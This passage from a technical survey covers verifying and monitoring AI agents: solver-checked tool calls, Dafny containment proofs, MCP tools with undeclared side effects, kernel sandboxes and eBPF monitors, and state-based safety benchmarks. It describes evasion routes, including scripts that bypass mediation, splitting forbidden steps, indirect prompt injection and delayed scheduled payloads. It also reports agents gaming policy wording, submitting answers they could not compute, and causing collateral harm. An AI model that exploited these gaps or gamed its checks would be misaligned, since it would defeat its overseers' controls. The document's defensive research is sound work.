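With Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 80.5% of retail tasks on the same benchmark without breaking Agent-C's rules, so low safe completion is not inevitable. This is not a failed replication, because the model was stronger, a solver checked the calls, and the rules were different. For example, Agent-C's rule for reading orders accepts any email address that leads to the order's owner, whether or not the customer supplied it.

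Soteria provides more direct evidence about recovery, because after a block its verified plan shows the model what it can do next. He et al. judge compliance by the trace and usefulness by the final state of the environment. They tested four models on 207 tasks, and no run with Soteria broke a rule. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 88.0% of airline tasks with Soteria. Without it, the model completed 64.0%, and only 52.0% without a violation. On retail tasks, Soteria raised completion from 53.5% to 90.4%.

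Much of the retail gain came from the plan rather than from blocking. Without the plan, Opus often gathered all the information it needed and then passed the customer to a human. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with files and other software, Soteria lowered the completion rate of two of the four models. Opus's rate fell from 30.2% to 18.6%, although only 11.6% of its runs without Soteria completed the task with no violation.

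Soteria's advantage over simpler monitors also depends on its planning budget. In five runs of the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini and a smaller budget, Soteria completed an average of 50.8% of tasks without a violation, compared with 48.0% for AgentSpec, and the confidence intervals overlapped.

### Getting the rules right

For Soteria, He and colleagues had a language model draft the rules and then checked them by hand, which took a few hours per benchmark. When they audited the results, they still found rules to correct and others to add. Kamath and colleagues report less difficulty. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the retail policy into Agent-C's language, and a small agent scored the same with the translated rules as with handwritten ones.

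That evidence covers only one policy and one agent, and Dantas and colleagues cite a low rate of correct translations, which is less encouraging. But that rate comes from a single benchmark, and the survey gives seven of its nine main claims its lowest certainty rating, meaning that further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures.

A rule can also match a policy's wording without serving its purpose. In one airline run without a monitor, GPT-5.4-mini upgraded a reservation to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled it without checking for flown flights. The benchmark gave full credit because the cancellation was the expected outcome. Soteria would have blocked the cancellation until the agent checked for flown flights. But its two cancellation rules don't test when the ticket became business class, so an agent that upgraded the ticket,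 looked the reservation up again and checked for flown flights would satisfy both.

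## Proofs about every possible tool call, and the assumption they rest on

Agent-C's guarantee holds whatever the model proposes, because a solver checks each call as it arrives. Moon and Varshney's containment verification instead proves by machine, once before deployment, that an agent framework refuses every forbidden action any model could request. The framework is the ordinary program that receives the model's tool calls and carries them out. This is the strongest case for writing safety rules at the tool boundary, since neither an attacker who controls the model nor a model that deceives its developers can make a verified framework break its rules. But the rules apply to events as the proof represents them, and they hold in the world only under an assumption that many real tools violate.

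### A model that may request anything

Moon and Varshney wrote their proof in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. They represent the language model as a function with no body that returns a value of type `Action`. This type lists the kinds of action the framework offers, such as reading a file or calling a tool. Because the function has no body, Dafny accepts a proof only if it holds for every possible value of that type. Treating an unknown component this way is called *havoc* semantics.

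Training and testing can at best show that a model rarely tries to read the payroll folder. A proof that uses havoc semantics also covers a model that tries at every step and makes its tool calls in whatever order would do the most damage. The company can therefore switch to a different or more capable model without repeating the proof.

### The three conditions and the theorem

The proof relates two descriptions of the agent. The abstract model *M* specifies what the framework may do, and the concrete system *I* describes how it operates. In both, a step starts in a state *s*, takes an action *a* from the language model, emits a *boundary event* *e* and ends in a state *s*′. The boundary event records what the framework lets through to the outside. For example, if *a* is a request to read a file that the language model may not read, *e* is an event meaning "no effect".

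A safety rule is a condition Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′) on one step. Since the state can store earlier events, this form also covers rules about order, such as Soteria's rule that a lookup must come before a cancellation. Each description has its own version of the rule, Π<sub>M</sub> or Π<sub>I</sub>. The engineer supplies a relation *R* between the states of the two descriptions and a relation *Q* between their events, and proves three conditions:

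1. The initial states match, so they are related by *R*.
2. Every concrete step has a matching abstract step. If *s*<sub>M</sub> and *s*<sub>I</sub> are related and the framework moves from *s*<sub>I</sub> to *s*′<sub>I</sub> on action *a*, emitting *e*<sub>I</sub>, then the abstract model can move from *s*<sub>M</sub> to some *s*′<sub>M</sub> on the same action, emitting some *e*<sub>M</sub>. The new states are again related by *R*, and the events by *Q*.
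3. Safety transfers. For every such pair of steps, Π<sub>M</sub>(*s*<sub>M</sub>, *a*, *e*<sub>M</sub>, *s*′<sub>M</sub>) implies Π<sub>I</sub>(*s*<sub>I</sub>, *a*, *e*<sub>I</sub>, *s*′<sub>I</sub>).

The first two conditions together form a forward simulation. The third is needed because a bad choice of *Q* could hide a violation. Suppose *Q* pairs the concrete event "opened the payroll file" with the abstract event "no effect". The first two conditions may still hold, and the abstract step is harmless, but the third fails because the concrete step breaks the rule.

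The soundness theorem also requires the abstract model to satisfy Π<sub>M</sub> at every step for every sequence of actions. The framework then satisfies Π<sub>I</sub> at every step, however the language model picks its actions. As in any forward simulation, the first two conditions ensure that every run of the framework has a matching abstract run, here with exactly the same actions. Π<sub>M</sub> holds at every step of the abstract run by the extra premise, so by condition 3, Π<sub>I</sub> holds at the corresponding step of the framework's run.

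### What Moon and Varshney verified

They applied the method to PocketFlow, a deliberately minimal framework in which an agent is a graph of processing steps. Its interface has four kinds of action, and the policy has three rules:

- The agent reads only files under a configured workspace folder.
- It calls only tools on an allowed list.
- It stops after a fixed number of steps.

Dafny accepted every proof for two test agents, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents to answer questions. Checking each path through the graph took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. Dafny then compiled the verified code to Python. In tests that mixed permitted and forbidden actions, the compiled program let through only permitted events.

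The guarantee still depends on several unproved assumptions. The policy must state what the company wants, and the relations *R* and *Q* must pair the right states and events. Dafny's checker and compiler must be correct, and so must the code that parses the model's output into an `Action`. The theorem is about the formal description *I* rather than the running Python, so it leaves out timing, concurrency and faults in the operating system or hardware.

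The policy is the weakest of these links, because a machine-checked proof can be correct and still leave the action that matters unrestricted. Moon and Varshney had language models write the specifications and proofs from a template, which had a field for tool calls but none for the documents that the second agent reads. A model given the agent's code identified the mismatch and left the field empty. The rule "every recorded tool call is on the allowed list" was then true because no calls were recorded. Dafny accepted the proof, and so did three automatic checks meant to catch weak specifications. A model without the code recorded the document reads in the tool-call field instead, so the rule applied to them.

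### Rules that such a proof cannot cover

Π can refer only to actions, events and recorded state, so Moon and Varshney exclude rules about the meaning of what the agent writes, such as truthfulness, non-deception and non-manipulation. A proof can establish that every message goes to a permitted address without establishing that any message is true. Rules about what an argument in a tool call means raise the same difficulty. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a study of runtime guardrails, gives the example of the predicate "contains PII" (personally identifiable information), which only a fallible judge can evaluate.

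The proof also cannot guarantee that an agent takes a required action, such as removing a copied secret key, because it restricts only what the framework lets through.

The proof covers secrecy only in part. Moon and Varshney say their method can prevent leaks of sensitive context to unapproved destinations, and a list of approved destinations does prevent them. However, no condition on single steps can express noninterference, so even with the proof, the delivery agent could reveal late payers to an approved courier through its choice of slot.

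### From modelled events to the world

The theorem applies to boundary events, which are entries in a formal model. To extend it to effects outside the model, Moon and Varshney assume *effect exclusivity*, which means that every outside effect the agent can cause passes through the checked interface and appears in the model as a boundary event. Under this assumption, every outside effect satisfies the policy.

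The assumption can fail if the agent has another route to the outside. For example, a script the agent wrote might connect directly to the mail server. Engineers can do a lot to prevent this. *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (2026) proves a similar theorem for a supervisor that checks an agent's actions against an abstract model, and lists this assumption as "complete mediation". Its remedies are sandboxing, which restricts the agent from below the framework, and a trusted broker that alone holds the credentials the tools need. *Proof of Execution* (2026) likewise relies on giving credentials only to the component that carries out effects. If the agent's process has no password for the mail server, its script cannot log in.

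Effect exclusivity can also fail inside a permitted call, if the tool does something the boundary event doesn't record. Brokers don't prevent this, because the tool legitimately holds its credentials. PocketFlow's policy is especially vulnerable because its rule for tool calls checks only whether the tool is on the list, so everything the tool then does counts as one permitted event. If the email tool is on the list, sending the slide deck to the launch group satisfies the policy, and the consultant receives it.

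### Tools that do more than their descriptions admit

Public tools give some idea of how often this happens. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard in which programs called servers offer tools to a model. Each tool has a name, an input format and usually a plain-language description. The model chooses tools from this information without seeing the code, and the protocol does not check that the information matches the code.

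*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared descriptions with code for 19,200 tools on 2,214 Python servers. It found 1,907 inconsistent tools, which is 9.93% of the total, or 11.20% of the 17,030 that had a usable description. In all, 775 servers (35%) had at least one inconsistent tool.

Most of these cases do not threaten effect exclusivity. In the most common type (35.4% of the inconsistent tools), the code does not do something included in the tool's description, which usually causes a task to fail. The direct threat comes from undeclared side effects, which occur in 24.8% of the inconsistent tools, or about 2.5% of all tools in the dataset (0.248 × 9.93%). An agent with 30 tools drawn at random from the dataset would have a 53% chance of getting at least one tool with undeclared side effects. But real agents get their tools in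 groups, server by server, and 183 servers (8.27%) account for 60.3% of the inconsistent tools.

The 2.5% is only a rough measure of the danger. It includes tools whose undeclared effect is heavy use of disk space or processing time, which many safety policies ignore. It also leaves out some tools with undeclared side effects, because Shi and colleagues counted each tool only under its main type.

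One of their cases is a tool described as converting a "local PDF file" to Markdown, but its code uploads the file to an outside service. Suppose an agent running on PocketFlow uses this tool on a confidential report in its workspace. The file is in the right folder, the tool is on the allowed list and the agent is within its step limit, so the run satisfies all three verified rules even though the report has been sent outside the company.

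Another tool places orders on a financial exchange. According to its description, the user must approve each order first, but the code submits the order immediately. A company that allowed the tool because of this description would have no approval step. A third tool, which is supposed to save generated code to a file, also changes the file's permissions so that it can run as a program.

The figures depend on an automatic detector. It collects each tool's code, follows calls to other functions up to three levels deep, and asks Claude Sonnet 4.5 both whether the description matches the code and whether the two conflict. Another prompt resolves any disagreement between the answers. Shi and colleagues checked 400 results by hand, 200 flagged as inconsistent and 200 passed as consistent. They found 8 false alarms and 5 misses, for a precision of 96.00% and a recall of 97.46%.

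That recall is too high for the full dataset, where the detector passed about eight tools for every one it flagged. If 5 in every 200 of the 15,123 tools it passed were inconsistent, it missed about 380. Its recall would then be about 83%, and the true share of inconsistent tools among those with descriptions would be about 13%. These estimates are uncertain because they are based on only five misses.

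An earlier study, *Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), analysed 10,240 MCP servers and found that on about 13% of them, less than 80% of the functionality matched the description. One server advertised read-only access to GitHub but contained a function that modifies user information. The 13% is not comparable with the 35% above, which counts every server with at least one inconsistent tool. When Shi and colleagues rebuilt the earlier study's method and ran it on their 197 confirmed cases, it detected 90.

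MCP lets a server label its tools as read-only or destructive, but a proof cannot rely on these labels. A post on the standard's official blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026) calls them hints, because a server can label a tool read-only and still have it delete files. Tools without labels count as potentially destructive. The post advises anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool cannot send data out to use network controls or a sandbox.

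### Tools that can do almost anything

The proof guarantees little about a shell tool, even if the tool's description is accurate. A shell tool takes a piece of text as its only argument and runs it as a command, so listing a folder and deleting it have the same type and differ only in the text. If the shell is on PocketFlow's allowed list, every possible command satisfies the rule about tools. Moon and Varshney accept that a generic shell "collapses the guarantee onto the primitive". The theorem is still true, but it establishes only that the agent used the shell.

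A more ambitious policy could inspect the command, but a command can start any program, including one that the agent has just written. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) models current agents as a language model joined to a general computing device that runs the programs the model writes. Amer and colleagues argue that no checker can determine for every program whether it will delete a file. A checker can refuse whatever it cannot analyse, as LEANGUARD does, but then the agent loses much of what makes a shell useful.

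Li (2026), in *ParseGap*, tested eight production coding agents and found that the approval check in each of them allowed some commands whose actual effects broke the policy. Li's alternative, ShellPlan, turns part of the shell back into typed tools. It translates each command once into a plan, a structured list of programs and arguments, and checks the plan against reviewed contracts that state which options and arguments each of 20 common utilities may receive. ShellPlan runs an approved plan itself, without passing the text to a shell, and refers anything else to a human.

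Li proved an effect-containment theorem for plans that use only these utilities. Such a plan starts only the programs it names and writes only to approved files, apart from a few listed exceptions such as temporary files made by the sorting utility. The theorem assumes that the installed programs and the settings outside the workspace are trustworthy, and that each utility behaves as its contract describes. Li tested parts of the second assumption, for example by checking how 1,213 command options read their arguments, and found no mismatches in the final version. Reviews of two earlier versions had found 14 security flaws, so the program needed careful testing as well as the proof.

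The contracts predicted effects well. In recorded runs of coding agents, Li applied a read-only policy that also allowed pytest, which runs a project's tests. Of the 398 approved commands, 348 were covered by contracts, and none of these had an effect outside the policy and the listed exceptions. Of the other 50, 44 did, and all 44 ran pytest. The theorem excludes pytest, the build tool make and the package manager npm because what they do depends on the project's own code.

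Li also ran ten models on attacks and harmless tasks, with nobody available to approve the commands that ShellPlan referred to a human.

| | No check | ShellPlan |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 62 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| Harmless tasks completed, six frontier models | 60 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| Harmless tasks completed, four smaller models | 33 of 40 | 18 of 40 |

Four of the ten harmless tasks were designed to use shell features that ShellPlan does not support. The frontier models completed all of the other six with or without ShellPlan. But in recorded runs of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, ShellPlan refused all 108 read-only steps because every command began by changing the working folder. Li expects that support for this command would be straightforward to add.

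### Using only reviewed tools

A defender of containment verification can reply that nobody has to give an agent a shell or an unknown MCP server. A company can choose a small set of tools, review their code, write a contract for each one listing everything it changes, and prove the policy against those contracts. This reply is correct but limited. The review would exclude the PDF converter, and even a brief one would probably remove many bad tools, because the inconsistent ones are concentrated on a few servers.

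Someone has to write these contracts and revise them whenever a tool changes. *Contract2Tool* (Suresh Babu and Iyer, 2026) argues that doing this by hand does not scale to hundreds or thousands of tools, and uses language models to infer the contracts from documentation and records of past runs. Agents given tools according to the inferred contracts completed 98% of 102 tasks, compared with 99% for handwritten contracts. But the 100 tools were synthetic, and the contracts were used to choose which tool to show the agent at each step. That requires a contract to include only the effects that the next step depends on, whereas a safety proof requires every effect. A record of the task's state before and after a call would not show an upload if the record did not track uploads.

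Narrow tools can also make an agent much less useful. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) gave four frontier models 729 office tasks on three business platforms. With ready-made MCP tools, the models completed 33% to 39% of the tasks. With a shell that could call the platforms' programming interfaces directly, they completed 73% to 79%. One task was to order an iPad. The agent with MCP tools found the iPad in the catalogue but had no tool for placing an order, so it opened a support ticket instead.

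The comparison probably overstates what a careful company would lose. Bechard and colleagues used public tool collections without adding missing operations, and nobody had chosen those tools for safety. The number of tools mattered less than their generality. On the platform ServiceNow, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 11.5% of tasks with 83 narrow tools and 73.6% with the shell. On ERPNext, it completed 55.6% with seven general tools that could create, read, change and delete any type of record, and 67.6% with the shell.

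A single tool that could send any request to a platform's interface closed most of the gap without a shell. A monitor can still infer little about such a call's effects from its type, but the call can reach only one platform, and the monitor can read from the request which record is involved and whether the call is meant to read or delete it. A company could write contracts for these requests more easily than for arbitrary programs. Bechard and colleagues did not test any safety policy on this tool, and to measure success they checked whether the requested change had happened, but not whether anything else had changed.

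## Observing and restricting the agent from the operating system

A company that gives its agent a shell can still limit what the commands do, because a program can change very little outside its own memory without going through the operating system. To open a file, start another program or connect to a network, it must send a request to the *kernel*, the core of the operating system. These requests, known as *system calls*, make up the trace at this level.

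When the PDF converter described earlier runs, the operating system receives requests to open the confidential report and to connect to an outside server. This makes the undeclared upload visible, and a rule that allows connections only to approved servers would block it. The rule would also apply to a shell command or to a script the agent had just written.

### How a sandbox enforces a rule

A sandbox sets its limits before a program starts, and the kernel applies them to that program and every program it launches. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) builds a sandbox from two Linux features, Landlock and seccomp. Landlock restricts which folders a program may read or write and which network ports it may use. Depending on the type of system call, seccomp can allow it, refuse it, or pass it to a supervisor program outside the sandbox.

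Sandlock enforces a rule differently depending on whether it can be decided before the run or only at each request. The rule "write only in the project folder" is fixed for the whole run, so the kernel can enforce it alone. The rule "connect only to the company's code server" depends on the address in each request, so the supervisor has to check every request. The supervisor then makes the connection itself, using its own copy of the address, so the program cannot change the destination after the check. If Sandlock cannot make a decision safely, it refuses the request.

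Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a command. Passing network messages through the supervisor raised the round-trip time from 20 to 55 microseconds, a negligible delay compared with the time a language model call takes. The sandbox did what the policy required in ten tests of permitted and forbidden operations, but these tests don't show that it would withstand a determined attacker. Wang and Zheng recommend a small virtual machine when mutually hostile users share a computer.

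Sandlock can also split a task into stages with different limits. One stage might read private data without network access and pass its result to a second stage, which has network access but cannot open the data folder. The kernel then enforces the kind of separation that CaMeL and FIDES build into the agent. But the sandbox does not inspect what the first stage passes on, so it does not replace the label tracking in those two systems.

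AI companies use sandboxes for their own agents. Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, part of the documentation for the coding agent Claude Code, describes a shell tool that runs commands within preset file and network limits, so the agent can ask the user for permission less often. On Linux, Anthropic uses the program bubblewrap to isolate files and sends network traffic through a proxy. After a research model at OpenAI gained limited internet access, the company switched to running frontier training without live internet access, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

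### Recording events with eBPF

Many kernel monitors use eBPF, a Linux feature that lets an administrator load small programs into a running kernel and attach them to events such as a file being opened. The kernel checks that a program will finish and use memory correctly before loading it, then runs it whenever the event occurs. The administrator doesn't have to modify the agent or rebuild the kernel.

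*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) points out that such a monitor is harder for a compromised agent to tamper with, because it runs inside the kernel and the agent does not. However, *Agent-Warden* (2026), which uses eBPF to track how processes and files influence one another, assumes that the kernel, its checker and the component that loads the monitor are trustworthy.

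An eBPF monitor can block some events but only observe others, a distinction that Basin and colleagues drew for monitors in general. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) builds this distinction into a policy language, so developers cannot compile a rule that the kernel cannot enforce.

### Effects that tool-call monitors miss

In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined how many ordinary rules the operating system could enforce. They collected 1,361 rules from the instruction files that 64 popular software projects provide for coding agents, and sorted each rule by the simplest kind of check that could determine whether it was followed.

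| What a check needs | Example | Share of rules |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's reasoning or messages | Explain your reasoning before making changes | 17% |
| The contents of files | Prefer one way of declaring variables | 38% |
| One operating-system event | Never push to the main branch | 29% |
| Several events or the flow of data | Run the full test suite before committing | 16% |

ActPlane can enforce only the rules in the last two rows, which make up 45% of the total. Few of them can be used as written. For example, the kernel can't enforce "Run the full test suite" until somebody specifies which command runs the tests. ActPlane therefore has a language model read the project and write the concrete rule. For a project written in Go, the rule blocks `git commit` unless the test command has succeeded since the last change to a source file.

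Zheng, Wu and colleagues tested 38 such rules on 190 prepared runs, 114 of which contained a violation. In these, the agent performed the forbidden operation either directly through a tool call or indirectly through a script or another program. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations. Three monitors at the level of tool calls (a language model, a set of text patterns and FIDES) detected 34% to 40%, and they handled almost none of the best-hidden violations correctly. ActPlane wrongly interfered with 18 of the 76 compliant runs, while the other three interfered with 24 to 28. Most of ActPlane's false alarms came from rules that a language model had written too broadly.

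These rules still depend on how a program produces its effect. The rule about `git commit` matches a program's name, so it would miss a different program that did the same job, although that program's file writes and connections would still be visible. With rules loaded but none triggered, ActPlane slowed a replayed agent session by 1.9% and a large compilation by up to 8.4%.

A second experiment used OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of 361 office and personal-assistant tasks. Without ActPlane, the agent behaved unsafely in 106 of them. ActPlane stopped 78 of these cases (74%). The 28 it missed included harmful messages, harmful file contents, and changes inside a separate service, such as a database, which the monitor did not observe. The success rate may be lower for prompt injection, because ActPlane's rules came from the task descriptions, and the tasks themselves called for the unsafe action.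 An injected instruction would not appear in the user's request.

### The missing purpose

The kernel receives requests to connect or to write, but nothing that identifies them as "send email" or "query database". *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents' actions, therefore treats kernel monitoring as a second line of defence. Kernel monitoring works well for actions that are always forbidden, but poorly for actions that are forbidden only in some contexts.

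*AgentLoupe* gives the example of a write to the system's scheduled-task file, which lists programs to run at set times. The write is proper if the user asked for a nightly backup, and probably improper if the user asked for a summary of a web page. Both cases can produce identical operating-system events, so by the condition for exact checking given earlier, no monitor that reads only those events can enforce the rule "change the schedule only when the user asks for it". A monitor could forbid every change, but that would also block the backup the user asked for.

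Adding the user's request to the record would distinguish the two cases, as the directory lookup did for the group email. But the monitor would then have to match each event to the request that led to it, which is harder on a busy machine, where many programs write files at once.

AgentSight, by Zheng, Yu and colleagues, makes this link after the events occur. One eBPF program reads the agent's traffic with the language model at the point where the agent's software encrypts and decrypts it. Another records process starts, file opens and network connections by the agent and its descendants. AgentSight then uses three clues to match the two streams:

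- The process that caused the event descends from the agent.
- The event happened within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model response.
- A file name, web address or command in the response also appears in the system call.

A second language model reads the combined record and judges whether the events fit the task.

The link breaks when the effect occurs later or in a process that doesn't descend from the agent. In the scheduled-script attack described earlier, the script runs in such a process, well after the time window has closed. A matching file name might still connect the script's effects to the agent, but AgentSight does not collect events from processes that don't descend from the agent.

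AgentLoupe instead labels the first event and passes the label on to later ones. When the agent sends a new prompt to the model, the kernel monitor numbers the prompt and labels the sending process with that number. Child processes inherit the label, and so do any files a labelled process writes and any processes that later open those files. When the scheduler opens the script an hour later, the label identifies the prompt that produced the script.

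As in information-flow control, such labels can spread to almost everything. To limit this, AgentLoupe starts a new label for each independent prompt and keeps a reference to the old one. It also refuses some transfers between sessions and records them as links instead. These limits could hide a real connection or leave a false one, and *AgentLoupe* reports no error rate for either.

The running costs are easier to compare, because both teams timed Claude Code on the same three kinds of work.

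| Task | AgentSight, in its own test | AgentSight, in AgentLoupe's test | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling a program | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

Each figure is an average of only three or five runs, and model response times vary, so differences of one or two percentage points may be noise. AgentLoupe's overhead during compilation is more credible, since compiling involves many file operations and few calls to the model. That overhead disappeared when label tracking was switched off.

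There is much less evidence on detection. In AgentSight's one security case, a coding agent followed a hidden instruction and sent a system file to an outside server. The tool reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model identified an attack with high confidence. Its other two cases concerned an agent stuck in a loop and delays among six cooperating agents. AgentLoupe traced two delayed attacks to the prompts behind them, one through the scheduler and one through an instruction file that a later session read. Neither paper measured how many attacks its system misses or how often it flags harmless work. Even if a system links an event to the right request, a language model still has to decide whether the request justifies the event, and it can be wrong.

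### Separating the agent's failures from the policy's

Sandboxes also block harmless work, so it is easy to blame an agent for a side effect of the rules. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of sandbox policies on 12 models using the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work. The strictest policy draws on security guidance from NIST, the US government's standards institute. It let the agent connect only to 205 listed domains and its own model provider, let it write only to its workspace and a few other folders, and gave it no administrator rights. Nobody told the agents about the policy, so they learned of each limit from an ordinary error message. Each model attempted every task three times under each policy.

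Davidovich and colleagues then checked whether each task was still possible under the strictest policy. The benchmark's reference solutions worked unchanged for 50 tasks. For another 32, they wrote new solutions that complied with the policy, for example by installing software in the workspace instead of system-wide. The other seven tasks were impossible. Six required the agent to write to a folder the policy made read-only, and one needed a file available only from a blocked site.

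The policy lowered success rates by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points across all 89 tasks, depending on the model, but by only 2.4 to 13.5 points on the 82 possible tasks.

Some of the benchmark's checks were also at fault. In one task, the agent had to compile the database program SQLite and make it available as a command. The original check searched only the usual system locations, which the agents could no longer write to, so it failed every attempt under the policy. A corrected check that also searched the workspace passed 80.6% of attempts. Four other tasks had similar checks, and correcting them helped in one of the four.

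The average fall across the 12 models was 14.3 points on all tasks, 8.6 on the possible ones, and 7.4 after the checks were corrected. About half of the apparent loss therefore came from impossible tasks and faulty checks. However, one error made the loss look smaller. In the task with the blocked file, 13 runs passed by submitting the expected number, although the agents could not have computed it from the file.

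The remaining loss was concentrated in the 32 tasks that needed a new solution. Success on these fell from 70.3% to 54.5%, while success on the 50 tasks whose reference solution still worked fell from 73.8% to 71.8%. Agents rarely gave up early. They more often ran out of time or submitted something wrong. On the full set of tasks, the average cost rose by between 16.0% and 167.3%, depending on the model. Grok 4.5 had the smallest loss of success and the largest rise in cost. Davidovich and colleagues did not measure how much security the policy provides.

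Better error messages might recover some of this loss. When Zheng, Wu and colleagues removed the explanations from ActPlane's messages, ActPlane still detected 75.4% of violations, but the agent then complied in only 31.4% of the detected cases, compared with 97.7% when the messages included explanations. Their test covered short continuations of prepared runs, so the benefit for whole tasks under a strict sandbox is unknown.

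The record of blocked operations is also weak evidence of what an agent was trying to do. Among runs with complete logs, 67.8% of those on impossible tasks contained at least one blocked operation, compared with 14.4% on tasks whose reference solution still worked. Runs that hit the network limit averaged 10.5 blocked connections. Davidovich and colleagues note that package installers retry failed connections automatically, and the log does not distinguish those retries from deliberate attempts to get around the rule.

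## Rules about the state of the world

A kernel monitor can record that a program wrote to a file, but a company usually cares about what the file, account or mailbox contains afterwards, and rules about world state govern that directly. The main argument for them is that most of the harm an agent can do is through changes to the world, and one rule about a change covers every route to it. For example, the rule "No storage outside the company ever holds a confidential file" applies to an email to the launch group, the PDF converter's undeclared upload, and a script that runs an hour after the agent has finished. Someone writing rules about calls has to think of each route separately.

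Sometimes harm is visible only in the outcome. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that installs a software package whose hidden installation script sends login credentials to an attacker. The agent's trajectory may contain only an install command and a success message, while the receiving server's log records the arrival of the credentials.

### Invariants, transition rules and preservation rules

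An *invariant* is a condition that every state must satisfy, such as "no account balance is below zero". Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, enforce invariants by looking one step ahead. Let δ(*s*, *a*) be the state that action *a* produces from state *s*, and let Φ be the invariant. The monitor allows *a* only if

δ(*s*, *a*) satisfies Φ.

If the initial state satisfies Φ, so does every later state, whatever the model proposes, but only if δ describes the tools correctly and nothing else changes the state. In the paper's tests with financial transfers, models tried to evade the rules, for example by splitting a forbidden operation into several steps. No attack succeeded, and the monitor blocked no permitted transfer. But the effects of a transfer are much easier to write down in full than those of an office mail system.

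A *transition rule* restricts the step from one state to the next. For example, an order in an online shop should not go from "delivered" to "cancelled". An invariant cannot forbid either status, because each is valid on its own, so a monitor has to compare the order's status before and after the step.

A *preservation rule* requires everything outside the task to stay as it was. If *M* is the set of items the agent may change, *s* is the state before the task and *s*′ is the state after it, the rule is

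*s*′(*x*) = *s*(*x*) for every item *x* ∉ *M*.

*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to clear all YouTube pages from the browsing history. The history also contains two pages from other sites whose addresses include the word "youtube". An agent that searches for "youtube" and deletes every result does what the user asked but also deletes those two pages. The evaluator checks that the YouTube pages are gone and that the other two remain.

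An invariant lists forbidden results, so it allows any harm its author did not think of. A preservation rule instead forbids every change it does not explicitly permit. Taken literally, this is too strict, because even a correct deletion changes timestamps, caches and logs. OSGuard's evaluators therefore check selected items, such as the contents of certain files, folder permissions and settings. Some checks can even detect whether the agent read a file. In one task, the user asks only where `secret.docx` is stored, and the evaluator uses the file's last access time to detect whether the agent opened it.

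### Scoring agents by what changed

OSGuard has 45 such tasks, adapted from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan kept the original instructions but changed the environment so that the agent had something to preserve or avoid. They used only tasks that their agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, could complete in the original environment. The agent completed all 45 modified tasks, so a benchmark that checked only for completion would have scored it 100%. It completed 28 of them (62.2%) safely and broke at least one of the added rules in each of the other 17 (37.8%).

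They then had a guard model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, review each action before it ran. Unsafe completions fell only from 17 to 15, and safe completions stayed at 28. The guard turned one unsafe run into a safe one and stopped another unsafe run, but also stopped a run that had been safe without it. Differences this small could be due to chance. In a separate test, the same guard correctly classified 79.9% of 324 single actions, but only half of the 58 that came from the modified tasks.

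Some of OSGuard's verdicts are debatable. In one task, the user asks the agent to save a presentation on the desktop as `pre.pptx`, but a file with that name already exists. The benchmark counts overwriting it as unsafe and expects the agent to choose another name. But the user may want to replace an old draft, and the state of the desktop does not show whether they do.

V3AST-Bench tests coding agents on 212 tasks, each containing a risk such as an unsafe package or a request to weaken a security setting. Programs check for harm in the state of files and databases, in event records such as server logs, and in the behaviour of the code the agent delivers. The event records are needed because an agent can, for example, send a password to an outside server without changing any file in the project.

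An agent may also cause no harm simply because it cannot do the task. Feng, Xiong and colleagues therefore pair each task with a *capability twin*, which involves the same kind of work without the risk. A task counts towards the safety score only if the agent completes the twin in all four attempts. The agent fails a counted task if it causes harm in any of four attempts at the risky version.

Claude Opus 4.8, running in Claude Code, passed 92.0% of the twins and caused harm on 20.9% of the counted tasks. Across 51 combinations of models and agent programs, the harm rate ranged from 18.7% to 97.7%. Agents with equal capability could differ widely in safety. In the agent program Codex, Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6-Sol both passed 97.2% of the twins, but Qwen3.8-Max caused harm on 24.3% of the counted tasks and GPT-5.6-Sol on 63.6%.

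These rates overstate the risk of a single attempt. An agent with a 10% chance of causing harm on each independent attempt would fail 34% of tasks under the four-attempt rule. In these tests, Claude Code also ran without permission checks and Codex ran without approvals or its built-in sandbox, so the results do not measure the risk of either program with those safeguards on.

In one run, the state check found harm that the agent had tried to avoid. The agent distrusted a program supplied with the task, so it tested the program on copied files in a folder it called a "sandbox". It then rejected the program and did the work another way. But the folder did not restrict where the program could write, and the evaluator found ten junk files in the real workspace.

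### Checking the state before each call

All these checks ran after the agent had acted. That is early enough in a benchmark's disposable environment, but once a company's slide deck has reached the consultant, the company can only limit the damage. To prevent harm, a monitor has to predict the next state from the current state and the proposed call.

The simplest method is to write conditions on the current state that make the result acceptable. If an order is still pending, the customer owns it and has confirmed the cancellation, then cancelling it should be fine. LEANGUARD, the system by Sankar and colleagues that checks calls against rules written in Lean, works this way. A policy can contain permits, which authorize a type of call, requirements, which must hold whenever they apply, and forbids, which block a call outright. For a context *c*, consisting of the proposed call, facts from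 the backend and the history so far, the admission rule is

allow(*c*) ⇔ (some permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no forbid holds) ∧ (no rule produced an error).

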